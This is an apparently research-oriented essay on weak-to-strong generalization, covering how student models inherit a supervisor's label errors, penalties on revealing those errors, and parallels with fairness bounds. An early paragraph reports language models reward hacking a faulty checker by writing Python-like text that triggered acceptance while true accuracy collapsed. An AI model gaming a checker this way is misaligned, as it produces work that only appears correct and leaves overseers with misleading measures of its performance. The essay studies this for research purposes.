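Many errors are partly random and partly patterned. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took 50,000 images labeled "animal" or "object" and relabeled a random 30% of the cats as objects. They then trained an image classifier until it matched every training label. On new images, the classifier labeled roughly 30% of cats as objects and classified other animals largely as before, even though "cat" was never a training label.

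The flips were random from one cat to the next, so the classifier could not have predicted which new cats the same process would mislabel. Its answers would still help an adversary, because they indicate what kind of animal is being labeled, and the error rate depends on the kind. Cats are one in six of the animals in that dataset, so the process mislabels 5% of all animals. When the classifier calls an animal an object, the animal is probably a cat, and the chance of a wrong label rises to nearly 30%.

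The distinction between random and systematic errors also matters in reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker rewards a model for correct answers but sometimes misjudges them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a checker's errors random if, given the correct verdict, they don't depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if they do. They trained two language models on sums of decimals with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer that contained the word "python", the models came to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. Those models could trigger the checker's errors through their answers. A student in weak-to-strong training can't influence its supervisor's errors,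 but it can lower its loss just by learning to predict them.

A pattern in the errors helps a student only if the student can learn it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty checkers, concludes that systematic errors behave much like random noise when a model can't turn them into reward. Leaky tests for programming problems, for instance, raised the reward during training without changing accuracy on new problems.

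Li and Cai give an exact version of this point for numerical predictions and students that are linear in the labels. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors in two settings both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the larger part of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can represent. A student that can't represent the supervisor's mistakes can't get below the floor on new questions, however long it trains. Whether real students get below it is an empirical question.

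### Revealing an error without repeating it

It is tempting to conclude that a student below the floor repeats the supervisor's errors. It doesn't have to. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions are easy and the supervisor gets them all right. The other 500 are hard, and it gets 40% of them wrong, equally often for either true answer. That makes 200 errors again, and the floor is again 0.722 bits. The student knows every true answer and can also tell which questions are hard. It puts 100% on the true answer when the question is easy and 60% when it is hard. Its loss is

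0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.971 ≈ 0.485 bits

That is 0.236 bits below the floor, so the student must reveal at least 0.236 bits about the errors, and it reveals exactly that. All 1,000 of the student's answers are correct, but the adversary can still infer information about the errors from the student's confidence. When the confidence is 100%, the label is certainly right, and when it is 60%, the label has a 40% chance of being wrong.

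Counting agreements would not reveal a problem here, since the student agrees with 800 labels, no more than a truthful student should. Only its confidence carries information about the label errors. If the adversary saw just the student's "yes" or "no" answers, it would learn nothing about the errors, because it already has the true answers. The student has learned where its supervisor is unreliable, which is useful knowledge, but the penalty penalizes it for all the information its confidence reveals about this.

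The student's answers stay right only because the supervisor errs on fewer than half of the hard questions. Suppose instead that the same 200 errors fall among 250 hard questions, so that the supervisor gets 80% of those wrong and everything else right. A student that knows the truth and recognizes the hard questions now fits the labels best by putting only 20% on the true answer to each of them. Its loss falls to 0.18 bits, and it reveals 0.54 bits about the supervisor's errors. It also gets all 250 hard questions wrong, which makes it less accurate than its supervisor. The same kind of knowledge about the supervisor goes from harmless to harmful when the supervisor's error rate on a recognizable group of questions passes one half.

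Conversely, a student that reveals nothing to an adversary with the true answers can repeat the supervisor's errors only by chance. If it were wrong more often where the supervisor was wrong, its wrong answers would help the adversary find the supervisor's errors. It can still make mistakes, as long as they are unrelated to the supervisor's. In Case A, a student that answers a random 10% of questions incorrectly, always with the same confidence, repeats about 20 of the 200 errors and makes about 80 mistakes of its own. It reveals nothing and answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The student that copied 100 errors and made no others was equally accurate but revealed 0.269 bits.

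## How much of the supervisor's error students absorb in practice

Real students may never get below the noise floor on new questions, because the patterns in the supervisor's errors are hard to learn, the labels are few, or training ends too soon. A penalty on revealing errors would then conflict very little with the rest of the training. Burns and colleagues measured how often their students agreed with the supervisor, including where it was wrong, and theorists have since worked out, for simpler models, which of the supervisor's errors a student learns.

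### Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy

The experiments covered 22 yes/no language datasets, chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and human preferences between chatbot replies. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on the language tasks. The share recovered on chess ranged from almost nothing to over 40%, depending on the supervisor and student, and on chat preferences it was usually about 10%.

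Burns and colleagues measured imitation by counting how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. Agreement was high for all three kinds of task and all model sizes, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. By the counting argument, students whose agreement exceeded that accuracy were repeating some of the supervisor's errors. They had not seen the test questions in training, so they had learned patterns in the errors and not just individual wrong labels.

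Agreement also gives a minimum for what the adversary can learn. Let a be the share of questions on which the student's answer matches the weak label. By Fano's inequality, the student's answer leaves at most H(a) bits of uncertainty about a yes/no label, where H(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. Therefore

I(s;e|y) ≥ H(w|y) − H(a)

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true, and the student agrees with 80% of its labels. The floor is H(0.7) = 0.881 bits, and H(0.8) is 0.722 bits, so the student's answers contain at least 0.159 bits of information about the supervisor's errors, however confident the student is.

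When the supervisor's errors are unevenly divided, this bound can be zero even if agreement is slightly above accuracy. In Case B, the bound is positive only when agreement exceeds about 82%, but the student's answers still carry some information about the errors at 81%. If its answers were unrelated to the errors among questions with the same true answer, its agreement on those questions would lie between the supervisor's accuracy and error rate. It could not exceed the accuracy, as long as the supervisor is right more often than wrong for each true answer. So the conflict between fit and penalty was already present in many of these students, which were trained with plain fine-tuning, at least for an adversary with the true labels.

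Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them and trained on the same objective. The trend also held when the researchers measured cross-entropy instead of yes-or-no agreement. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data, and cite similar findings in research on distillation, where one model trains on another's predictions. The trend may not carry over to human supervisors, because large models can probably imitate people more easily than they can imitate smaller models.

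### Accuracy that peaks before training ends

Students absorbed more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. On the chat preference data, a student much larger than its supervisor often became more accurate on true labels at first, then much less accurate before it had seen all the training data once. This decline came too early to be explained by ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's labels on examples it had not seen before. When the two models were close in size, the student's accuracy usually kept rising throughout training.

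To estimate how much this lowers performance, Burns and colleagues stopped each run at the point where accuracy on true test labels was highest. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping where agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. On the chat preferences, the gain was about 5 points. For a supervisor with 80% accuracy and a ceiling of 95%, a 15-point gain in PGR equals a little over 2 points of accuracy.

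They do not count choosing a stopping time this way as a valid method, because it uses the true labels. But an error-predicting adversary also needs true labels, and a developer who has a trusted sample could use it to choose a stopping time instead. Choosing that single number probably takes far fewer labels than learning which questions the supervisor gets wrong. To be worth using, a penalty would have to do better than early stopping with the same labels.

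At the end of training, the student's activations contained more information about the true labels than its answers did. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with true labels on the original pretrained model's activations averaged 72% accuracy, while full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the classifier with true labels raised the classifier's accuracy to 78%, noticeably higher than that of the weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the true answers easier to recover from the activations, although the student's answers partly followed the supervisor.

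### A loss that lets the student disagree

The most successful method in the paper for language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. It adds a second target to the training, the student's own current answer:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy on the weak label + α × cross-entropy on the student's rounded answer

The rounded answer is "yes" if the student's probability is above a threshold and "no" otherwise. The method sets the threshold so that half of the answers in each batch round to "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

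Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 90%. Plain training pulls the student towards 20%, which could change its answer to "no". At α = 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, so the student becomes slightly less sure but still answers "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With the same supervisor and ceiling as before, this increase would raise the student's accuracy from about 84% to 92%.

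The gain came mainly from the student repeating fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a handful of settings, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. Using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training also helped less. For large gaps between the models, the advantage fell from about 15 points of PGR to about 5.

The method's obvious weakness is that it reinforces the student's answer even when that answer is wrong. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it gave little or no help when student and supervisor were close in size. But unlike the adversary, it needs no examples of the supervisor's errors.

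The confidence loss and the penalty also encourage different behavior in the student. A student might know every true answer, recognize every wrong label and fit the combined target exactly. With yes/no weak labels and α = 0.75, it would put 100% on the true answer where the label is right and 75% where the label is wrong. Its answers would all be true, but its confidence would reveal every wrong label. An adversary with the true labels would penalize this student as much as a perfect imitator. So a lower rate of copied errors under the confidence loss doesn't show how large the penalty would have been.

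### Errors that are easy to imitate

If large students copy few errors because the errors are hard to learn, errors that are easier to learn should do more damage. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors. In one experiment, they trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized language model computes for science questions. The student could use all of the features, including the subset available to the supervisor, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and its rate of agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy.

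When they replaced these labels with true labels flipped at random, keeping the accuracy the same, the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, and the student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. The student had averaged out the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

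Another set of tests used the language datasets and again held the error rate fixed. The researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, the shortest questions, random questions, or questions on which a well-trained large model was especially sure or unsure. The students' results varied widely. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a very easy pattern to learn, students absorbed them much faster than the errors of a real weak model. With random errors, accuracy often improved throughout training.

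In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's judgment of the proposed answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor just by copying it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, PGR had reached about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here it averaged 0.046 and varied a good deal between tasks.

This last setup is artificial, but students that are very good at predicting people may have the same problem. Such a student could predict the weak label about as easily as if it were written in the question. The confidence loss would then offer little protection, because it relies on the student keeping its own initial answer. The case for a penalty is strongest for these students, but the penalty also conflicts most with the weak labels.

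### When a worse fit means better answers

Fitting the labels less closely does not in itself help students. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the supervisor less well, especially early in training, but were no more accurate. Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement either.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a worse fit does measure an improvement. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions and squared loss, so y, w and s are now numbers: the true value, the supervisor's prediction and the student's. The average squared distance between s and w is the misfit, which is the student's remaining loss on the weak labels. The theorem states that

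E[(s − y)²] ≤ E[(w − y)²] − E[(s − w)²]

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.08.

The proof treats each way of answering all the questions as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points. The proof assumes that the truth is a reachable point, that any mixture of two reachable points is also reachable (the set is convex), and that training takes the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor's answers.

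1. Move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, to s + t(y − s). This point is reachable, so it can't be closer to the supervisor than s is. Writing out the squared distances gives 2t × E[(y − s)(s − w)] + t² × E[(y − s)²] ≥ 0.
2. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero. The second term disappears, which leaves E[(y − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
3. Split the supervisor's error into two legs, y − w = (y − s) + (s − w), and square it. The average is E[(s − y)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2 × E[(y − s)(s − w)]. The last term is not negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the sum of the other two.

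Geometrically, the truth, the supervisor and the student form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the squared distance from the student to the supervisor.

In this example, a perfectly correct model would have a misfit of 0.20, because its distance from the weak labels is the supervisor's error. The student's misfit is 0.08 lower, and its error can be at most that difference. If the student could get much closer to the supervisor and had a misfit of only 0.02, the theorem would allow an error of up to 0.18. A student that can match the supervisor exactly has no misfit, so it isn't guaranteed to improve on the supervisor.

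Part of what the theorem counts as error may only be caution. In Case A, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the student at the noise floor bases its prediction only on the true answer and puts 80% on it. Its misfit is 0.16 and its squared distance from the truth is 0.04, which add up to the supervisor's error of 0.20. The student has an error of 0.04 even though all its answers are right.

The theorem applies to a student that has come as close to the weak labels as it can, and whose remaining misfit comes from the limits of what it can represent. A penalty moves the student away from that closest point. The extra misfit may bring it nearer to the truth or take it somewhere else, as the added label noise apparently did, so the theorem is not a reason to increase the misfit.

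### What the misfit result assumes

The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network, which is a common way to adapt a pretrained model. The assumption that the student can represent the truth exactly is harder to meet. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and that train on a finite number of labels. This version adds terms to the bound that shrink slowly. The terms that depend on the number of labels fall with its fourth root, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

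The added terms matter in practice. The researchers used small transformers to supervise a larger pretrained one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the student's gain over its supervisor closely tracked the misfit. But in the results they list for one dataset, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors, by between 0.04 and 0.17. With the best supervisor, this simple formula gave a limit of 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07. The formula was still useful for choosing between supervisors, since the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error.

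They also swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better features. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The same reversal happened without a swap when both models had very little pretraining data, because the simpler model learned better features from it. A large misfit is therefore a good sign only if there is reason to believe the student can represent the truth better than its supervisor.

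Most classifiers do not meet the convexity condition, because the step that turns scores into probabilities breaks it. According to Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the result in 2025 to a wide family of losses but still needed convexity. The newer analysis drops that condition and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. It averages over the random outcomes of training for both models, and the bound becomes

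student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + remainder

The remainder depends on how far the student's predictions are from those of an average supervisor. Retraining the supervisor with different data or a different random start would give somewhat different labels, and the average is over all the supervisors that could have produced this student. If the student's predictions equal this average, the remainder is zero.

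For squared loss, the misfit in the formula is then the scatter of individual supervisors around their average. The student does not inherit this part of the error, which includes mistakes due to chance in a single training run. Errors that all the supervisors share, such as a blind spot common to every small model or every human labeler, remain in the average, so the student inherits them in full.

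Xu and colleagues also analyze cross-entropy. For the usual measure of the student's error, the misfit term in their bound reverses the roles that the student and supervisor have in the standard training loss, so that loss can't be substituted for it. The analysis favors students that make confident predictions, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss. The researchers improved their students by adding a reversed cross-entropy term to the training loss.

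### Which errors pass to the student

For a student that learns the closest function within a linear set, Li and Cai give an exact formula for the gain. Besides the error that the student filters out because it can't represent it, the formula counts the student's own error, which would remain even after training on true labels:

gain over the supervisor = filtered error − the student's own error

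If a supervisor has an error of 0.20 and the student filters out 0.12 of it, the student absorbs the remaining 0.08. If the student would have an error of 0.03 after training on true labels, its total error is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, which is 0.09 lower than the supervisor's. If its error after training on true labels were above 0.12, it would end up worse than the supervisor.

A student with features similar to the supervisor's will therefore tend to share its wrong directions as well as its right ones. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and Cai, found that gains in practice depend on how well the two models complement each other, not only on the supervisor's accuracy. This fits the results on science questions with the artificial supervisors, whose features were all available to the student.

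Limiting the number of weak labels can have the same filtering effect, even when student and supervisor are the same kind of model. In the linear case studied in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student fits all its weak labels exactly, using the smallest weights that can do so. If it has 1,000 adjustable weights and at least 1,000 labels, the only solution is an exact copy of the supervisor. With 600 labels, it learns only part of what the supervisor learned, missing some of the truth as well as some of the errors.

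Whether the student improves on the supervisor depends on how the inputs vary. If they vary equally in all directions, the student keeps on average 60% of both the truth and the error in the supervisor's weights in each direction, and does no better than the supervisor. If they vary much more in some directions than in others, the student keeps more of the supervisor's weights in those directions, and may keep more of the truth than of the error. If it does, it outperforms the supervisor for some range of label counts, though with too few labels it can lose too much of the truth.

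The paper also considers a student with more features than its supervisor. If there are fewer weak labels than student features, adding labels eventually removes the gain. If there are fewer features than labels, more labels only help, but the student has to be wide enough to gain anything. The paper cites language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding labels beyond a certain point removed the student's advantage even when the student was much larger than its supervisor.

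### Data, capacity and stopping time

Neural networks that learn their own features behave in a similar but less orderly way. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a small network supervised by a linear one. Each example contains noise and an easy clue to the answer, a hard clue, or both. The supervisor learns only the easy clue, so it guesses when the hard one appears alone. When both appear, it uses the easy clue to give the right label, and the student can learn the hard clue from those labels.

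In a simulation, the supervisor was 85% accurate. With 75 weak labels, the student memorized them all and did about as well as the supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it clearly outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it was at first nearly perfect on new examples while still disagreeing with many of its training labels, but its accuracy fell as training continued. Oh and colleagues prove that the early success occurs under their assumptions. They have observed the later decline but not proved it, and in their experiments it often brought the student down to the supervisor's accuracy or lower. They attribute the decline to mislabeled examples, which come to dominate training because correctly labeled ones stop influencing it once the student fits them well.

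They repeated the experiment with images of two handwritten digits, some of them dimmed until they were almost invisible, and asked whether the digits were odd or even.

| Weak labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 |

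The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests. But these are averages of only five runs, and the student's accuracy typically varied by one to four points between runs, so the decline could be partly chance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, show that the length of training limits what a model learns in linear regression. Gradient descent first learns the directions in which the inputs vary most. After N examples, it has learned the directions whose variance is above a cutoff proportional to (log N)²/N, and almost nothing in the others. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowers the cutoff by a factor of about 5.6. A student therefore learns the supervisor's errors in the most variable directions early and learns the rest only if training goes on long enough.

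The effect of student capacity varies across these results. A student needs enough capacity to represent the supervisor's errors, but in the language experiments, larger students copied fewer of them. The larger students may have found the true answers easier to learn than the supervisor's mistakes, and their training was too short to make them learn the mistakes too.

The objection assumes that students fit the weak labels closely enough to reveal the supervisor's errors on new questions. This is therefore most likely to hold for a student that can easily represent its supervisor's mistakes, has many weak labels and trains until it fits them, and least likely for one that stops early or whose features differ from the supervisor's. At the stopping point in the analysis by Oh and colleagues, the student gives the true answer to every training question, including all the mislabeled ones. An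 adversary that already had the true labels would get no information from those answers, and the penalty would begin to oppose the weak labels only if training continued.

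## Accuracy limits for invariant representations, applied to label errors

Fairness researchers have studied a similar conflict. They want a classifier to predict an outcome well without revealing a protected attribute such as gender, and they have proved how much accuracy it loses by hiding the attribute. Their proofs hold for any attribute, so they also apply when the outcome is the weak label and the attribute is whether that label is wrong.

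### Base rates, demographic parity and equalized odds

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would repay, is 80% in one group and 60% in another. The classifier satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of each group. It satisfies equalized odds if the two groups have the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and also the same approval rate among applicants who would not.

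A perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds, because it approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. But it approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other, which violates demographic parity. To satisfy parity it has to make mistakes, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for how many. If p₀ and p₁ are the base rates of the two groups, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity obeys

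error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let r be the share of group 0 that the classifier approves. If r differs from p₀, the classifier must have made at least enough mistakes to account for the difference, so its error rate in group 0 is at least |r − p₀|.
2. Under parity, the classifier approves the same share r of group 1, so its error rate there is at least |r − p₁|.
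3. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r can't be shorter than going directly, so the two error rates add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

For the bank, the error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. The bank could turn down a quarter of the reliable applicants in the first group, or approve half of the unreliable ones in the second. Either is consistent with the theorem, and the bound doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If all the errors fall on a small group, the overall error rate can stay low.

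Most methods reach parity only approximately. If the approval rates still differ by d, the same argument gives a minimum of |p₀ − p₁| − d.

### What parity cost on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, which has 45,222 records from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 points. They trained a small neural network against an adversary that predicted gender from the network's last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight in training. The last column below gives the relaxed bound for each measured parity gap.

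| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's plus women's error rate | Parity gap (points) | Minimum for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 16.9% |

Overall error rose from 15.7% to 20.1% as the parity gap fell from 18.9 to 2.8 points, which fits the theory in direction but not in detail. As the adversary's weight rose to 5, the gap nearly disappeared and overall error rose by less than one point. The minimum for the sum rose by almost 16 points over that range, but the network was already making more errors than the minimum required. Most of the increase in overall error came between weights 5 and 50, where the minimum hardly changed, so it probably reflects the difficulty of training against such a heavily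 weighted adversary more than the limit itself.

A method that achieves parity with little loss of accuracy may also have left some of the attribute in the representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared several methods on seven prediction tasks, and none removed the protected attribute completely. They suspect that earlier reports of benefits from invariance came from methods that had failed in this way. On a version of the census data with a larger difference in base rates, their strongest method lowered the chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner from 89% to 79%. When they required invariance only among people with the same outcome, as equalized odds does, the chance was 86%.

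### The information plane

Zhao and Gordon's theorem covers only a student's final answers. Zhao and colleagues derived similar limits, measured in bits, that also cover the student's probabilities. They plot every possible representation of the input as a point on what they call the information plane. The horizontal axis is the number of bits the representation carries about the target, and the vertical axis is the number it carries about the protected attribute. The ideal representation is at the bottom right corner, carrying everything about the target and nothing about the attribute. A constant output is at the bottom left. The unprocessed input is at the top right if it determines both the target and the attribute, as their main theorems assume.

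The attainable points form a convex region, because choosing randomly between two representations for each input and revealing the choice can achieve any weighted average of their points.

Two theorems give the most important points on the edge of this region. Let t be the target and a the attribute, both binary, and let Δ be the difference in base rates.

- A representation that reveals nothing about a carries at most H(t) − Δ × H(a) bits about t.
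- A representation that carries all H(t) bits about t reveals at least I(t;a) bits about a.

Each limit can be reached by some representation. Outputting the target itself reaches the second. For the first, suppose "yes" is more common in group 1. If the representation is independent of the group, then in at least a share Δ of cases the target would be "yes" for a member of group 1 and "no" for a member of group 0. Predicting the target in those cases means predicting the group, and a representation that contains no information about the group leaves all H(a) bits of uncertainty.

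The set of attainable points is convex, so it includes the straight line between these two edge points. Any representation above and to the left of that line is therefore worse than some attainable alternative. On the census data, Zhao and colleagues calculated that a representation independent of gender could carry up to 0.628 bits about income. The best of their four methods carried only 0.216 bits and still revealed 0.092 bits about gender. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable because census records don't determine income, but it shows how little the theoretical limit constrained these networks.

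### The weak label as target and the error as attribute

The translation to weak-to-strong training goes term by term.

| Fairness research | Weak-to-strong training |
|---|---|
| Target | Weak label, w |
| Protected attribute | Error, e |
| The two groups | Questions the supervisor labeled correctly and questions it mislabeled |
| A group's base rate | Share of "yes" among the weak labels in that group |
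| Demographic parity | The output-only adversary learns nothing: I(s;e) = 0 |

In Case B, the supervisor outputs "yes" for 350 of the 800 pieces of code it labels correctly, or 43.75%, and for 50 of the 200 it mislabels, or 25%. The difference in base rates is 0.1875. Multiplying this by H(e), 0.722 bits, gives a loss of 0.135 bits of label information. The weak labels contain 0.971 bits per question, so a student can hide the errors completely from the output-only adversary and still carry 0.836 bits about the labels, or 86%. A student that fits the labels perfectly reveals at least 0.018 bits about the errors, the amount found earlier for the perfect imitator.

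In Case A, the supervisor says "yes" to half of the pieces it labels correctly and half of those it mislabels. The difference in base rates is therefore zero, and invariance doesn't reduce accuracy. The perfect imitator is already in the ideal corner of the information plane, with full information about the weak labels and none about their errors.

Equalized odds is less useful here. It would compare questions with the same target, which is the weak label. This is equivalent to giving the adversary the weak label, which would let it detect label errors from a truthful student's answers but not from an imitator's, since those only repeat the weak label. An adversary given the true label instead compares questions with the same true label.

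### An output that hides the errors but follows the supervisor

Zhao and colleagues construct a variable with three kinds of value to prove that their first limit is attainable. In Case B, the construction gives a student with three outputs: "yes" with certainty, "no" with certainty, and an 80% probability of "yes". The table doubles the example to 2,000 pieces of code so that the counts are whole numbers.

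| Student's output | Label yes, correct | Label yes, error | Label no, correct | Label no, error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain "yes" | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 80% "yes" | 300 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 20% |
| Certain "no" | 0 | 0 | 900 | 225 | 20% |

The supervisor's error rate is 20% for every output the adversary sees, so the output gives the adversary no information about the errors. When the student is certain, its loss is zero because the label always matches its prediction. On the 375 pieces in the middle row, its loss averages 0.722 bits per piece. Its average loss over all 2,000 pieces is therefore 0.135 bits, which is exactly the minimum.

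If we round the 80% to a "yes", this student agrees with 1,925 of the 2,000 labels and repeats 325 of the supervisor's 400 errors. It disagrees with the labels on 18.75% of the mislabeled pieces and none of the others, so it also meets Zhao and Gordon's bound exactly. An adversary who knows the true answers would learn 0.540 of a possible 0.675 bits about the errors from the student.

The student can't build this output from the weak labels alone, because it has to treat some correct "yes" labels differently from the wrong ones, and some wrong "no" labels differently from the correct ones. In *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) prove that if the target and attribute are both yes/no and related, an output computed only from the target can't carry information about the target without revealing something about the attribute. In Case B, suppose the student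 gives some output with probability g when the label is "yes" and h when it is "no". That output then appears with probability 0.25g + 0.75h on mislabeled questions and 0.4375g + 0.5625h on correctly labeled ones. These are equal only if g = h, which makes the output independent of the label.

So a student can hide the errors in Case B and still fit the labels only if it knows something about where the errors are. One that knows every true answer as well as every weak label has all the information it needs. Such a student could simply tell the truth, but the information plane ranks truth below imitation:

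| Student in Case B | Bits about the weak label | Bits about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation | 0.971 | 0.018 |
| Three-valued output | 0.836 | 0 |
| Perfect truth | 0.296 | 0.047 |

The truthful student fits the labels worse than the imitator and reveals more about the errors, so it is strictly suboptimal on the information plane. The penalty weight λ determines which attainable point training selects, but with this adversary no positive weight makes the truthful student the best choice.

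### With the true label, the limit becomes the noise floor

An adversary that knows the true answer compares questions within each class of true answers, so defeating it requires demographic parity separately for buggy and clean code. Among buggy pieces, the supervisor answers "yes" when it is right and "no" when it is wrong, so the base rate of "yes" is 100% among correctly labeled pieces and 0% among mislabeled ones. Among clean pieces, these rates are reversed. In both classes the difference is 1, the largest possible.

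This is the extreme case in fairness research, where the target is the attribute. Zhao and colleagues' first limit becomes H(w|y) − H(e|y), which is zero on yes/no questions because the two entropies are equal. A student that gives this adversary no information carries none about the weak label beyond what the true answer already gives. Its loss on the weak labels therefore can't fall below H(w|y), the same noise floor found earlier by a different argument.

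| | Output only, Case A | Output only, Case B | True label given, Case A | True label given, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in base rates | 0 | 0.1875 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest weak-label loss if nothing leaks | 0 | 0.135 | 0.722 | 0.675 |
| Least leakage with a perfect fit | 0 | 0.018 | 0.722 | 0.675 |

Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives the same result for final answers. If a student answers "yes" equally often on correctly labeled and mislabeled buggy code, its disagreement rates with the supervisor on those two groups add up to exactly 100%. If such a student agrees with all the correct labels, it must disagree with all the wrong ones.

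Holding the true answer fixed also makes the constraint more stable when base rates change. Parikh and colleagues show that invariance within each outcome class survives such a change, while overall invariance generally does not. Likewise, if bugs become rarer but the supervisor and student behave as before on buggy code and on clean code, a student that gave no information to the adversary with the true answers still gives none. The result for the output-only adversary can change, as in the earlier example with only 100 buggy pieces.

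### Numerical labels

For numerical targets and squared loss, Zhao and colleagues also prove that if the output doesn't help predict the attribute, it can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the target's variance, where ρ is the correlation between the target and the attribute.

Suppose a weak label is the true value plus a signed error unrelated to the true value. If the true values have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, the labels have a variance of 5 and ρ² is 0.2. A student that reveals nothing about the signed error must then have a squared loss of at least 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the loss of a student that outputs the true values. The output-only adversary therefore enforces the noise floor without receiving true values as input, although training it still requires them to determine the errors.

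The trick doesn't work for yes/no questions, where a wrong label is always the opposite of the true answer. The true answer determines the direction of any error, so an adversary that predicts the signed error would penalize the truthful student too.

### More than two answers, and more than one adversary

*Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) extends the first limit to targets with any number of values, but still requires a yes/no attribute. The total variation distance replaces the difference in base rates. It is the share of one group's labels that would have to change to match the other group's distribution.

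For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 four-option questions on which each option is correct 250 times. It gets 800 right, including every question whose answer is A, and guesses A on the 200 it doesn't know. The label is A on all the mislabeled questions and on 31.25% of the others, so the distance between the two label distributions is 0.6875. Hiding the errors loses at least 0.496 of the 1.86 bits in the labels. With four labels instead of two, a student can keep some of the fit without knowing where the errors are. It could repeat every B, C and D and replace each A with one of those three at random. Each of the three answers would then be as common among mislabeled questions as among correctly labeled ones, and the output would still carry 0.87 bits about the labels.

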